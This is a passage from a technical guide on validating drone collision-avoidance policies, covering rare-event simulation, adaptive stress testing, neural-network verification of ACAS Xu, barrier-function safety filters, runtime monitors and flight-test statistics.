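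Espindle and colleagues used paired runs to decide whether TCAS 7.1 was safer than 7.0. Against aircraft without TCAS, the two versions had nearly the same risk ratios, at 12.29% and 12.46%. Comparing individual encounters gave much clearer evidence for the upgrade, showing that it would prevent about 105 NMACs per billion flight hours and cause fewer than two.

The number of encounters needed depends on how many end in an NMAC with the policy on. With 100 NMACs, the ratio is uncertain by roughly ±20%, and with 400, by roughly ±10%. If 0.3% of encounters would end in an NMAC without the policy, and the ratio is 0.15, an engineer needs about 890,000 encounters to observe 400 NMACs with the policy on. *What Matters in the Effectiveness of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems?* (2023) gives 100,000 to a million encounters as the typical size of each subset in validation studies for crewed aircraft.

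These intervals do not account for a poor encounter model. TCAS 7.0 had a ratio of 12.46% against aircraft without TCAS in the American model but 23.1% in a European one, and simulating more encounters would not reduce this difference. Espindle and colleagues attribute much of it to vertical manoeuvres. In the American model, 60% to 75% of aircraft fly level, depending on height, compared with 35% to 55% in the European one. TCAS tracks aircraft less accurately when they suddenly start to climb or descend.

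### Why each hazard needs its own ratio

An overall risk ratio can hide a hazard that the policy handles badly. Suppose 1,000 simulated collisions would happen without the policy:

| Hazard | Collisions without the policy | Risk ratio | Collisions with the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed obstacles | 800 | 0.02 | 16 |
| Other drones | 150 | 0.10 | 15 |
| Birds | 50 | 0.60 | 30 |
| **All** | **1,000** | **0.061** | **61** |

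The policy prevents only 40% of the bird collisions, and birds account for almost half of the collisions that remain. The overall ratio of 0.061 therefore doesn't show that the policy meets the suburban example's limit for gulls, even though it is below that limit of 0.10.

The overall ratio is an average of the three ratios, weighted by each hazard's share of the collisions without the policy, so it changes with the mixture of hazards even if the policy stays the same. Doubling the number of masts in the test would improve the overall ratio to 0.043. On a route beside a gull colony with ten times as many bird encounters, it would rise to 0.23.

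Engineers should therefore test each hazard separately, with enough collisions in each test to give a narrow confidence interval. Even if all 30 remaining bird collisions are unresolved, the 95% interval for the bird ratio is still about 0.48 to 0.75. Ten times as many bird encounters would narrow it to about 0.56 to 0.64.

The same problem can arise within a single hazard. The example drone easily avoids a gull hovering near its path, but at cruising speed it cannot achieve its margin from one approaching head-on. If the test contains few head-on gulls, the bird ratio will look good. For crewed aircraft, Underhill and Weinert say that a system should meet the requirement on each encounter model separately, because weighting one model more than another is hard to justify without knowing the traffic density. A policy would then have to pass against helicopters as well as aeroplanes.

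### Finding rare collisions

Most encounters in an ordinary Monte Carlo simulation are harmless. Katz and colleagues point out that estimating a near mid-air collision (NMAC) probability of one in a billion with this method would take billions of encounters. Several other methods find the dangerous encounters sooner.

#### Importance sampling

In importance sampling, engineers draw dangerous encounters more often than they occur in the encounter model, then correct for this by giving each one a weight:

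weight = probability under the encounter model / probability under the new sampling scheme

Suppose 1% of gulls fly head-on at the drone, and an engineer makes them half of a sample of 10,000. Each head-on gull has a weight of 0.01/0.5, or 0.02, and each of the others has a weight of 0.99/0.5, or 1.98. If 4,000 head-on gulls and ten others hit the drone, the estimated collision probability is

(4,000 × 0.02 + 10 × 1.98) / 10,000 = 0.010

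Espindle and colleagues used importance sampling, drawing 95% of their horizontal miss distances from below 500 ft and 47.5% of their vertical ones from below 100 ft. As a result, about 45% of their encounters were set up as near mid-air collisions (NMACs), compared with 0.3% in the model. Importance sampling and a simulation of a million ordinary encounters both gave an NMAC probability of 0.0030 without the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), but importance sampling converged with a fraction of the encounters.

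The method can miss failures where the engineer did not expect them. In the gull example, one collision that was not head-on counts as much as 99 head-on collisions, so a few more like it could noticeably change the estimate. Espindle and colleagues chose their scheme after finding out which encounters TCAS failed to resolve. A learned policy may fail in different encounters. For instance, it may turn a wide, harmless pass into a collision, and their scheme rarely samples wide passes.

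#### The cross-entropy method

The cross-entropy method finds a sampling scheme automatically. Kroese, Rubinstein and Glynn, in *The Cross-Entropy Method for Estimation*, describe it as an adaptive form of importance sampling. For a drone, it could work like this:

1. Draw a batch of encounters and simulate them with the policy.
2. Select those in which the drone came closest to a collision, such as the closest 10%.
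3. Adjust the sampling scheme so that it produces more encounters like them, taking the weights into account.
4. Repeat until a good share of the encounters end in a collision.
5. Use the final scheme for importance sampling.

Kim and Kochenderfer (2016) applied the method to estimating the risk of aircraft collisions.

Chan and Kroese warn in *Improved Cross-Entropy Method for Estimation* that the estimate can become unreliable when an encounter has many random variables, and they propose a variation that avoids this. A gull that changes its acceleration along three axes ten times a second for 20 seconds involves 600 of these variables. If the sampling scheme made each value 1.1 times as likely as the model does, the 600 ratios would multiply to more than 10^24. A few encounters can then carry almost all the weight in the estimate. The scheme may also concentrate on one kind of failure,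 such as collisions with gulls from the left, and rarely sample another.

Subset simulation avoids the need to choose such a scheme by dividing a rare event into more common steps. If 10% of encounters bring a gull within 20 m, 10% of those bring it within 6 m, and 10% of those end in a collision, the collision probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.001. After each step, the computer generates new encounters from those that got close enough. *Efficient Estimation of Probability of Conflict between Air Traffic Using Subset Simulation* reports that the method can reduce the number of samples needed by a factor of ten or more.

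#### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing searches for the most likely way a system can fail. It applies reinforcement learning to the drone's surroundings instead of the drone, so a second algorithm learns how to turn a gull or change the wind to make the drone's policy fail. The algorithm receives a reward for causing a collision, or a penalty based on the miss distance if no collision occurs. It is also penalized for unlikely movements, so a gentle turn that causes a collision scores higher than a violent one.

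The algorithm does not need access to the internals of the system under test, so it also works on a neural network. The version that Lee and colleagues used on ACAS X prototypes only had to control the simulator's random numbers. They searched 100 encounters between two aircraft and found an NMAC in 18. In some of these, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds before a pilot responded, so the pilot's climb or descent brought them closer together.

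With three aircraft, the search found NMACs in 25 of 100 encounters. In some, the aircraft exchanged coordination messages in pairs, and all three received conflicting messages. ACAS X then gave them all the same climb rate to follow, so they gained no vertical separation. The developers already knew of this fault and were working on it.

The researchers also searched for cases in which one system failed and the other did not. One search of 2,700 encounters found 28 flight paths on which only ACAS X had an NMAC, and a separate search of the same size found 39 on which only TCAS did. An engineer could use the same method to find encounters that a retrained policy handles worse than its predecessor.

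The algorithm was designed to cause failures, and most of those it found would be extremely rare in real flight, so the 18 NMACs in 100 encounters do not show how often ACAS X fails. An unsuccessful search does not prove that a system is safe, because the algorithm may have missed a possible NMAC, as Lee and colleagues say. Their simulated sensors were also free of noise, so the search could not find failures that depend on measurement errors.

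*Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023) describes a related method that fits a fast statistical model to the results of a slow simulator and uses that model to decide what to simulate next. The method can search for failures and estimate their probability, but it could miss a narrow region of failures between the points it has simulated.

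### Why simulated results can be too good

The most obvious mistake is to give the policy perfect tracks. If the tracker misses a share m of the gulls, and the policy has a risk ratio R₀ for those it is told about, the overall ratio is roughly

R = m + (1 − m) × R₀

A policy with a ratio of 0.05 on perfect tracks therefore has a ratio of 0.145 if the tracker misses one gull in ten. This exceeds the suburban limit of 0.10, and no improvement to the policy could bring it below the limit.

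Leaving out smaller errors can also bias the risk estimate. *What Matters in the Effectiveness of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems?* compares conventional estimates for TCAS and ACAS Xa, the version of ACAS X for airliners, with simulations that vary the sensor errors and the pilots' responses. The conventional estimates of NMAC probability were often too low, and consistently more so for ACAS Xa. A simplified simulation can therefore exaggerate the advantage of the newer system. Pilot behaviour contributed more to the unresolved risk than sensor errors did. The example drone has no pilot on board, but its response varies with payload, battery charge and wind, so the simulation should vary these conditions too.

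Intruders that fly straight at constant speed are too easy a test, and Riedel says that testing only against them has proved insufficient. In the American simulations, TCAS 7.0 had a ratio of 10.8% when the other aircraft flew level and 16.1% when it did not. The difference could be larger for the example drone, because a gull can turn further in the last second than the drone can swerve.

A policy may also do well because its test encounters resemble its training encounters. Testing the policy on new encounters drawn from the training model can show whether it has merely memorized particular flights. But if every gull in that model turns at no more than 2 m/s², the test won't show how the policy handles a gull that turns at 5 m/s². Engineers should therefore also test the policy on a model built from different data, preferably by different people. Lee and colleagues report that the NMAC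 probability of ACAS X was 17%, 20% and 54% lower than that of TCAS on three sets of encounters. Reporting only the last set would greatly overstate the benefit.

Finally, engineers can tune a policy to the test. Suppose they train 20 equally good versions that fail independently of one another, each with an expected 150 NMACs in the test. By chance, the best of the 20 will typically have only about 127. Its measured ratio will be about 0.127, although its true ratio is still 0.15.

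Repeated testing is a normal part of development. Katz and colleagues report that the ACAS X team spent 15 months alternating between simulated tests and changes to the system. But the final ratio should come from encounters that nobody used to choose or adjust the policy. Drawing new encounters from the same model does not help if engineers have spent months tuning the policy to that model's errors. They need to keep a separately built model for the final test. If the policy fails and they retrain it, that model is no longer unseen.

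## Proving properties of the policy and guarding it in flight

A policy that never collides in a million simulated encounters may still turn towards a gull in a situation the simulations didn't include. Neural-network verification addresses this before flight by proving that a property holds for every input in a stated range. A safety filter works during flight, changing any command that would break a stated condition, and doesn't require a proof about the network itself.

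### How a solver checks a whole range of inputs

A property consists of a range of inputs and a condition on the output. For the example drone, one property might be that the policy moves the drone left whenever the tracker reports a gull 20 to 30 m ahead and 1 to 2 m to the right of the path. That range contains infinitely many positions, so sampling cannot confirm the property.

Many networks consist of weighted sums followed by a simple function called a ReLU, which passes on a positive number and replaces a negative one with zero. Suppose a toy policy receives only x, the gull's distance to the right of the path in metres, and outputs

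y = max(0, 2x − 1) − max(0, 1 − x)

The drone moves left if y is positive. To prove that it moves left for every x from 1 to 2, a solver first bounds the input to each ReLU. The first input, 2x − 1, stays between 1 and 3, so its ReLU outputs it unchanged. The second, 1 − x, is never positive, so its ReLU outputs zero. The policy is therefore y = 2x − 1 over the whole range, and since y is at least 1, the drone always moves left.

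If the range starts at x = 0 instead, each ReLU can be on or off, and the solver has to split the problem into cases. It will find an input such as x = 0.5, for which y is −0.5 and the drone moves towards the gull. An engineer can replay this counterexample in the simulator.

The number of cases can double with each ReLU, so 300 ReLUs can produce about 2 × 10^90 cases. In *Reluplex*, Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every network. Their solver starts with values that may contradict one another and repairs them one at a time. It splits a ReLU into two cases only after repairing it five times. Splitting about a tenth of the ReLUs was often enough, because the tighter bounds then settled the rest.

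### What the solver found in the ACAS Xu networks

ACAS Xu, the version of ACAS X for larger drones, stores its horizontal manoeuvres in a table of more than 2 GB. Researchers trained 45 small networks to reproduce the table in less than 3 MB. Each network has 300 ReLUs and five inputs: the distance and direction of the intruder, its relative heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The network scores five instructions: "clear of conflict", which means that no turn is needed, and weak and strong turns to either side. The system selects the instruction with the lowest score.

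The researchers checked ten properties, including these:

| Property | Networks checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer for 4 |
| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" is never the worst-scoring instruction | 36 | Proved for 1, counterexamples for 35 |
| If the intruder is directly ahead, the network never advises "clear of conflict" (two versions) | 42 for each version | Proved for all |
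| If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the network advises a strong right turn | 1 | Proved |
| If vertical separation is large, the network never advises a strong turn | 1 | No answer |
| If vertical separation is large and the last instruction was "weak left", the network advises "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Counterexample |

The last counterexample showed a real disagreement between the network and the table, which the developers planned to remove by retraining. The 35 counterexamples to the second property were harmless because they came from the networks' bias towards repeating their previous instruction, which the developers judged acceptable. A failed proof may therefore mean that an engineer wrote the wrong property.

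The 41 proofs of the first property took about 110 hours of computing in total. Their correctness also depends on the solver's arithmetic. *Reluplex* used floating-point numbers for speed, and its developers say their checks on rounding errors increase confidence but do not guarantee a correct answer.

### One decision and a whole flight

A proof that the network advises a strong right turn does not show that the turn prevents a collision. The example drone's policy could be proven to swerve away from every head-on gull and still hit one, because at cruising speed the drone moves only 1.0 m sideways before the gull arrives. Each decision also changes the inputs to the next, and a policy that runs ten times per second makes ten decisions between detecting that gull and meeting it.

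To prove a property of the flight, engineers have to combine the network with a model of how both aircraft move. The solver starts with a set of possible states, encloses every state the aircraft could reach after one decision, and repeats from there. It usually has to make each enclosure slightly too large. If each step makes the enclosure 10% too wide, after 20 steps it is 6.7 times as wide as it should be and may overlap the intruder even when no real flight path does.

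Such analyses have given different results for different networks. *Towards Verification of Neural Networks for Small Unmanned Aircraft Collision Avoidance* (Irfan, Julian and colleagues, 2020) found that small changes to the input could change a network's advice, but that the complete modelled system still never reached a collision. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype Is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) found that the ACAS Xu networks could lead to collisions that years of proofs about single decisions had not ruled out. These collisions occurred even with perfect sensors, instant obedience to each instruction and an intruder that flew straight.

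### Larger networks and camera images

Solvers have improved greatly since 2017. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest between 13 tools. An ACAS Xu network, with about 13,000 adjustable parameters, is now one of the smaller problems. The largest network in the contest has 138 million parameters and classifies photographs, but some of the properties the tools must check for it allow only one pixel to change.

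The width of the input range matters as much as the size of the network. In one set of tests, the contest's winning tool attempted 60,000 proofs on image classifiers trained to make proofs easier, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per proof. It ran out of time on 5% of the proofs, or 14% for the hardest network. One classifier labelled 83.5% of ordinary test images correctly, but the tool could prove that the label stayed correct for only 66.0% of images if every pixel could change by up to 2 steps on a scale of 255. A similar network labelled 57.2% correctly, and the tool could prove that the label stayed correct for 35.5% with changes of up to 8 steps.

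Pixel changes are also a poor model of how the camera image changes in flight. If the drone moves slightly sideways, the edges of nearby objects shift and new surfaces come into view. One benchmark models a moving camera, but only by about 0.01 mm or 0.00025°. At 15 m/s, the example drone travels 0.01 mm in less than a millionth of a second.

Some researchers attach a second network that generates images from a few numbers, so the solver can work with those numbers instead of pixels. A benchmark for an aircraft that taxis by camera uses four numbers: the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error, and two that vary the scenery. The solver can then cover a useful range of positions, but the proof applies only to images that the generator can produce, which may not include a gull in front of a bright cloud.

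Most proofs about whole flights cover much smaller problems. Ladner and colleagues include a stability proof for a simplified quadrotor that moves in two dimensions and whose network has only 275 parameters. For the example drone, verification is realistic for a policy that receives ten numbers from a tracker, but not for one that receives a depth image.

The solvers may contain mistakes too. The contest deducts 150 points for a wrong answer and awards 10 for a right one, and some of its benchmarks are there only to catch faulty solvers. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built the runner-up in two months with the AI coding agent Claude Code. An applicant should run every counterexample on the real network and repeat important proofs with a second, independently written solver.

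### Control barrier functions

Many safety filters use a control barrier function, h, which is a number calculated from the drone's state that is zero or positive when the drone is safe. The filter permits a command only if

dh/dt ≥ −γh

where γ is a positive constant. When h is large, it may fall quickly. As h approaches zero, its permitted rate of fall also approaches zero, so h can never become negative. This holds only if h starts at zero or above and the drone can always carry out a permitted command.

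The obvious choice for a mast is h = d − 1.6, the drone's distance from the mast minus the margin in metres. Since h falls at the drone's speed v, the filter enforces v ≤ γ(d − 1.6). With γ at 1 per second, the example drone could keep flying at 15 m/s until it was 16.6 m away, but would then have to brake at 15 m/s², almost three times its limit. Reducing γ to 0.38 would keep the braking within the limit, but the drone would have to start slowing 41 m from the mast, and it doesn't detect the mast until 30 m.

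A better function also subtracts the distance the drone needs to stop. Qi, Yang and Xia (2024), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Filter for Multicopter Collision-Free Tracking under disturbances*, build theirs on the same idea, by comparing the drone's closing speed with the highest speed from which it could still stop in time. For the example drone, in metres:

h = d − 1.6 − 6 − v² / (2a)

As before, the drone covers 6 m before its braking takes effect, and a is 5.66 m/s². At 15 m/s, h reaches zero when the mast is 27.5 m away. When the drone detects the mast at 30 m, h is 2.5 m.

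Flying forward reduces h at the rate v. Braking at a rate b shortens the stopping distance and so adds vb/a. The inequality becomes −v + vb/a ≥ −γh, which gives the least braking the filter must apply:

b ≥ a(1 − γh/v)

| Distance to the mast | h | Least braking if γ = 1 per second | Least braking if γ = 5 per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 2.5 m | 4.7 m/s² | 0.9 m/s² |
| 29 m | 1.5 m | 5.1 m/s² | 2.8 m/s² |
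| 28 m | 0.5 m | 5.5 m/s² | 4.6 m/s² |
| 27.5 m | 0 | 5.7 m/s² | 5.7 m/s² |

With a larger γ, the filter intervenes later and more abruptly. In both columns, it never needs more than full braking while h is positive, because h already includes the drone's braking limit.

Wind can push the drone off the calculated path. Qi and colleagues add a correction to the command and prove that the drone then stays within a slightly enlarged safe set. By their formula, with γ at 1 per second, a disturbance of up to 2 m/s² can push the closing speed 1 m/s above the safe speed. The example drone could then reach the edge of its margin still moving at 1 m/s and would need another 9 cm to stop.

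### A filter on a fast vision-based policy

*High-Speed Vision-Based Flight in Clutter with Safety-Shielded Reinforcement Learning* tests a barrier filter on a policy that works from depth images. The filter finds the nearest obstacle point in the image and makes the smallest change to the policy's acceleration that satisfies a barrier inequality. This takes 0.09 milliseconds on average and always less than 0.4.

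The researchers flew the policy with and without the filter in eight unfamiliar simulated scenes, with 50 flights in each:

| Target speed | Success without the filter | Success with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| 3 m/s | 84.5% | 88.75% |
| 5 m/s | 94.0% | 100% |
| 7 m/s | 52.25% | 75.0% |
| 9 m/s | 37.25% | 47.5% |

At 7 m/s the filter removed almost half of the failures, a large benefit for so little computing. In complex scenes, it intervened in 13% of control steps. A quarter of the flights at 7 m/s still failed, even though the paper describes the filter as keeping commands within a "provably safe set". Some of these drones may have got stuck instead of crashing, which the researchers consider the more likely problem at 3 m/s, but the table does not separate stuck drones from crashed ones.

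The published method leaves several gaps through which a collision could occur. It considers only the nearest point that the camera has detected. Its inequality contains the drone's velocity but not the obstacle's, so it treats everything as fixed. It also has no limit on acceleration:

B̈ + α₁Ḃ + α₀B ≥ 0, where B = (distance)² − (safety radius)²

Dots stand for rates of change. If an engineer set α₁ to 2 and α₀ to 1 for the example drone, the filter would require braking at 7.5 m/s² as soon as the drone detected the mast. The drone cannot brake that hard, and without delays it could stop in the space available by braking at 4.0 m/s². The researchers tune the two coefficients by trial and report that larger ones make the filter too cautious and smaller ones make it ineffective.

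### Correcting the observation instead of the command

Zongo and Wei compared two filters on a learned policy that keeps delivery drones apart when satellite positioning is unreliable. Every second, the policy slows a drone down, holds its speed or speeds it up, in steps of about 2.6 m/s. Both filters first calculate the most dangerous positions and speeds consistent with the reported ones. At the setting that worked best, the calculated positions of two drones are up to 84 m closer together along each axis than the reported ones.

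The first filter applies a barrier inequality to this worst case and overrides the policy's command if necessary. The second leaves the command alone and gives the policy the worst-case positions as its input. These are the near misses per simulated episode, each with about 65 drones, where a near miss means passing within 100 m:

| Severity of the position errors | Policy alone | With corrected observations |
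|---|---|---|
| None | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.01 |
| 1.00 (worst) | 0.67 | 0.08 |

Correcting the observations cut near misses by 90% on average across all the severities tested. Overriding the commands made no measurable difference, and at one setting it made things worse.

Zongo and Wei attribute this to the barrier checking only one second ahead. The policy has learned sequences of speed changes that resolve a conflict over many seconds, and an override interrupts them. The drone's limited choice of commands must also contribute, because a single speed change alters its position by less than 3 m over the next second, which is very little compared with 100 m.

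The researchers point out that they wrote their barrier by hand, added it only after training, and gave it just three commands to choose from, so the result is limited evidence against command filters in general. They also acknowledge that a command filter's inequality gives an explicit guarantee that does not depend on the policy, while a corrected observation helps only if the policy responds well to it.

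The correction has to match the real errors. When the filter assumed errors much smaller than the real ones, near misses were almost as frequent as with the policy alone. With accurate positions, the filter appears to do harm, although the difference between 8 near misses in 100 episodes with it and 2 without it could be chance. The method also assumes that every drone's reported heading is correct.

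### Monitors that switch to a backup

Runtime assurance often uses a simpler design than a barrier filter. A monitor watches the untrusted controller and hands control to a trusted backup when a safety limit is near. The F-16 fighter has such a system, which rolls the wings level and pulls up when it predicts a crash into the ground.

ASTM F3269 is a standard practice for this architecture. It treats the learned policy as a "complex function" that engineers need not trust, and surrounds it with a trusted safety monitor, a trusted switch and one or more trusted recovery functions. The applicant chooses the limit and the recovery manoeuvre. How much credit an authority gives for the monitor depends on the certification case.

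The choice of recovery manoeuvre determines how much control the policy has. Suppose the example drone's backup is to brake to a hover, and the monitor checks it ten times per second, or every 1.5 m of flight. At 30 m from a mast, the monitor can let the policy continue, because the drone will still be 28.5 m away at the next check. At that check the monitor has to switch to the backup, because the drone would otherwise pass the 27.5 m limit before the following one. The policy therefore has control for a tenth of a second, and the drone brakes for every mast in its path.

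If the backup is a sideways swerve, the drone can wait to start it until it is about 17 m from a thin mast and still keep its margin. The policy then has most of a second to act. But the monitor has to check that the space beside the mast is clear, which makes the monitor more complicated and harder to trust.

A switch can also be abrupt. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe a system that blends the two controllers:

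command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command, where λ = e^(−βh)

Here h is the smallest safety margin the aircraft would have if it started the backup manoeuvre now, and β is a constant. The system finds h by simulating the backup manoeuvre in flight. When h is large, the pilot has almost full control, and when h reaches zero, the backup has full control. If the example drone used full braking as its backup for a mast, h would equal the one in the braking calculation. With β at 1 per metre, the backup's share would be 8% at detection and 37% when h fell to 1 m.

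The researchers tested the system in September 2024 on a modified F-16, with a human pilot who deliberately tried to break the limits. The backup maneuver was a level 180° turn. The limits included an altitude range of 18,700 to 22,700 ft, a boundary that the aircraft must not cross, and a load of 0.2 to 4 g on the pilot. The aircraft completed all 14 test points over five flights and stayed within the altitude limits and the boundary, including when it approached an altitude limit and the boundary at once.

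The system capped the commanded load, but the aircraft overshot the command and exceeded the load limit by fractions of a g because its controls behave in a more complicated way than the model. The aircraft also bounced gently while the pilot pushed against an altitude limit, and the system began to intervene further from the floor than necessary. Singletary and colleagues say that a small extra margin or a better model would remove the overshoot. They accepted the bouncing to leave the pilot some control.

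These flights are good evidence that a barrier-based system can restrain an uncooperative controller on a fast, complicated aircraft. None of them involved a learned policy or a moving hazard, and the researchers leave avoiding other aircraft to future work. An earlier version stopped a quadrotor flying at more than 100 km/h before it crossed a fixed boundary, which is closer to the example drone's problem of avoiding a mast.

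Blending the policy's commands with the backup's works less well for dodging. If the policy swerves left around a gull while the backup swerves right, an equal mixture of the two sends the drone straight ahead. The backup therefore has to steer to the same side as the policy, unless going that way is dangerous.

### When no safe command exists

All these guarantees assume that the drone starts in a safe state. If the example drone detects a wire at 15 m while cruising, h is already −12.5 m, and no filter can stop the drone in time. Nor can a filter protect the drone from a wire that the sensor misses. Safety therefore depends as much on the assumed detection distance as on the inequality.

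Two constraints can also contradict each other, so that no command satisfies both. For example, a drone might need to accelerate left at 4 m/s² or more to clear a gull, but at no more than 2 m/s² to avoid hitting another drone. Singletary and colleagues combine constraints by using the smallest margin, and Qi and colleagues use a smooth approximation of the same rule, but neither method can produce a safe command where none exists. In the smooth version, the corrections for two equally close obstacles on opposite sides cancel out.

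In *Safe multi-agent motion planning under uncertainty for drones using filtered reinforcement learning*, Safaoui, Vinod and colleagues (2023) try to prevent such dead ends with a filter that corrects a learned plan over several future steps. The filter requires the plan to end in a state from which the drones can stay safe. The next plan can then reuse the rest of the old one, so there should always be a permitted command. The method needs a central computer to direct all the drones, and it covers only fixed obstacles and the drones that computer controls.

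Its guarantee is also a probability. The engineer sets a maximum acceptable collision risk and can divide it among the plan's steps. A limit of 1% over 20 steps allows 0.05% per step. Over 1,000 steps beside an obstacle, those allowances add up to 50%, so the engineer has to set the limit for the whole flight, not just one short plan. The calculation also assumes that the errors follow a normal distribution of known width, which satellite positioning errors among buildings often do not.

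When no command satisfies every constraint, the filter must still output one. Zongo and Wei select the command that violates the inequality by the least. ACAS X avoids this problem because it penalizes commands instead of prohibiting them. Katz and colleagues add that, during flight, ACAS X can increase the penalty on an instruction, such as a descent near the ground, without forbidding it.

### Why a bird defeats the usual guarantee

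A braking filter works for a mast because the drone can hover beside it indefinitely, but an approaching gull can still hit a hovering drone. Under the same braking rule, a drone meeting a gull head-on at a closing speed of 30 m/s would have to stop and then fly backwards as fast as the gull. Allowing for the delay and the 2.3 m margin, it would have to detect the gull at about 94 m.

Swerving takes less room, but a guarantee then has to cover anything the gull might do. Suppose the gull can accelerate sideways in the same direction as the drone, starting at the moment of detection:

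| Gull's assumed sideways acceleration | Detection distance needed to guarantee 2.3 m |
|---|---|
| 0 | 39 m |
| 2 m/s² | 54 m |
| 3 m/s² | 69 m |
| 5 m/s² | 227 m |

The last row is unrealistic, because the gull would have to accelerate for more than seven seconds and would end up moving sideways at 38 m/s. But a brief turn at 5 m/s² is quite possible. Assuming a lower acceleration leaves no guarantee against a sharp turn, while assuming 5 m/s² throughout the encounter makes the filter impossible to satisfy.

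A more realistic model would limit the gull's speed and the length of its turn, but even the distance in the first row exceeds the 30 m at which the example drone detects a gull, so no filter can guarantee the margin at cruising speed. The engineer can still use a filter to rule out swerves towards the gull, but has to rely on the measured risk ratio for everything else.

A filter that protects the drone from a mast can make it harder to avoid a gull. The drone's tilt limit caps its combined braking and sideways acceleration. If the filter is braking at 4 m/s², the drone can accelerate sideways at only 4 m/s² instead of 5.7, and at full braking it cannot swerve at all. Engineers should therefore simulate every encounter both with and without the filter to find any collisions the filter causes. Some encounters should have a gull arrive while the drone is braking for something else.

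## Flight testing and the difference between simulation and reality

Every simulated collision rate depends on models of the drone, its sensors and the hazards it meets. Engineers use flight tests to check whether those models are right. Flight tests cannot replace simulation for measuring collision risk, because engineers cannot fly enough encounters and the most important ones are too dangerous to stage.

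### How much a clean record proves

If a policy fails in a share p of encounters, the probability that it completes n independent encounters without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 1% and n = 300, this is 4.9%. A team that flies 300 encounters without a collision can therefore conclude, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 1%. More generally, the upper bound after n encounters without a collision is roughly 3/n.

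In the suburban example, the drone may hit a gull in at most 1% of encounters, so 300 encounters without a collision would be just enough. But a policy needs to be much better than the limit to pass such a test reliably. If its true failure rate is 0.5%, it has a 78% chance of at least one collision in 300 encounters. To have a 90% chance of passing, it needs a failure rate of about 1 in 3,000. If the team decides in advance to allow one collision, it has to fly 473 encounters instead of 300.

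The team could fly fewer encounters by putting the drone on a collision course every time. The share of failures would then directly estimate the unresolved part of the risk ratio, and 29 encounters without a failure would show that it is below 0.10. However, these flights could not measure induced collisions, because every encounter would have ended in a collision without avoidance.

The encounters also have to be independent and typical of those in service. Suppose a team flies 30 encounters a day for ten days, and each day's flights share the same light, wind and sensor calibration. If those conditions determine whether the policy works, the team has only ten independent results, and the bound rises from 1% to 26%.

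Flights are much more useful for checking the simulator. Suppose the simulator predicts that the example drone, flying at 8 m/s, clears a head-on gull by 2.3 m. In 20 real flights against an imaginary gull, the average clearance is 1.8 m, with a standard deviation of 0.2 m. The drone never comes within 1.3 m, the distance at which it would touch the gull, so counting collisions shows only that the failure rate is below 14%. But the 95% confidence interval for the average clearance is 1.7 to 1.9 m, which is strong evidence that the simulator overestimates the clearance by about half a metre.

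### How ACAS Xa used its flight tests

The developers of the airliner system ACAS Xa used flight tests in this way. Katz and colleagues describe two major developmental tests, in which the team flew 279 scripted encounters and used the data to correct and validate its simulation tools. Pilots also gave feedback on the alerts, and the flights exposed several performance problems.

Even if all 279 encounters had gone perfectly, the upper bound on the failure rate would still have been about 1.1%. The encounters also could not have measured the rate of near mid-air collisions, because developmental tests use only geometries that keep the aircraft safely apart throughout. Katz and colleagues say that such tests are not meant to show that a system meets its safety requirements.

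ACAS Xa then flew across the United States for nine months in an operational evaluation, a type of test in which ordinary airline pilots use the system in whatever encounters occur. The team found that it had to adjust the tracker and update the logic for traffic alerts, which warn pilots of nearby aircraft without ordering a manoeuvre. A similar programme for TCAS had led its developers to raise the height below which the system withholds some alerts. Scripted flights had not exposed these problems, probably because nobody had thought to test for them.

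Under the 2023 edition of ASTM F3442, an aviation authority can require physical evidence that a detect-and-avoid system meets its performance criteria. The applicant can get this evidence from field tests against real targets, or from laboratory tests against representative ones if data confirm that the two are equivalent. Simulation is for cases where physical tests are impractical, such as difficult corner cases or very large numbers of encounters, and the applicant must still support it with a sample of physical test data.

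ASTM does not specify the size of that sample in these clauses, and its test method was still under development in 2023. An applicant therefore has to agree with the authority on how many flights to make and how closely the results must match the simulation.

### Measuring the differences

An engineer can measure most differences between a simulator and reality separately, before flying a complete encounter:

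| Source of difference | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| Aerodynamics | Command sudden tilts and stops with different parcels, near walls and in wind, and log the drone's response |
| Delay | Flash a lamp in front of the camera at a recorded time, and log when the software detects it and when the drone starts to tilt |
| Sensor noise | Fly past a target at a surveyed position and compare that position with the tracker's estimate |
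| Weather | Record the same target in rain, fog and dry air |
| Light | Record it against sky, trees and walls, and with the sun low behind it |
| Track dropouts | Log how often the tracker loses a visible target, and for how long |
| Intruder behaviour | Track real birds and drones from the ground and compare their turns with those in the encounter model |

Measuring delay requires accurate clocks. At a closing speed of 30 m/s, a 50-millisecond difference between the camera's clock and the flight controller's looks like a position error of 1.5 m. ASTM requires all functions in the system to use a consistent time basis that still works if GPS is lost.

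A simulator should match how long the real tracker's dropouts last, as well as their average rate. Suppose the tracker updates ten times per second and loses the target in 10% of updates. If the simulator drops each update independently, the probability that any given five consecutive updates are all missing is 1 in 100,000. But if the real tracker loses the target for half a second at a time, a five-update gap begins about once every five seconds. During each gap, a head-on gull gets 15 m closer to the cruising drone.

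### Fitting a simulator to flight logs

Engineers use flight logs to tune the simulator. They simulate each logged manoeuvre, add up the squared differences between simulated and measured positions, and adjust the settings to minimise the total.

A small example can explain the missing half metre. Suppose an imaginary gull appears to the drone's software at time zero. The log shows that the drone has moved 0.31 m sideways after 0.8 s and 1.41 m after 1.2 s. The simulator uses the formula

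sideways movement = ½ a (t − t_d)²

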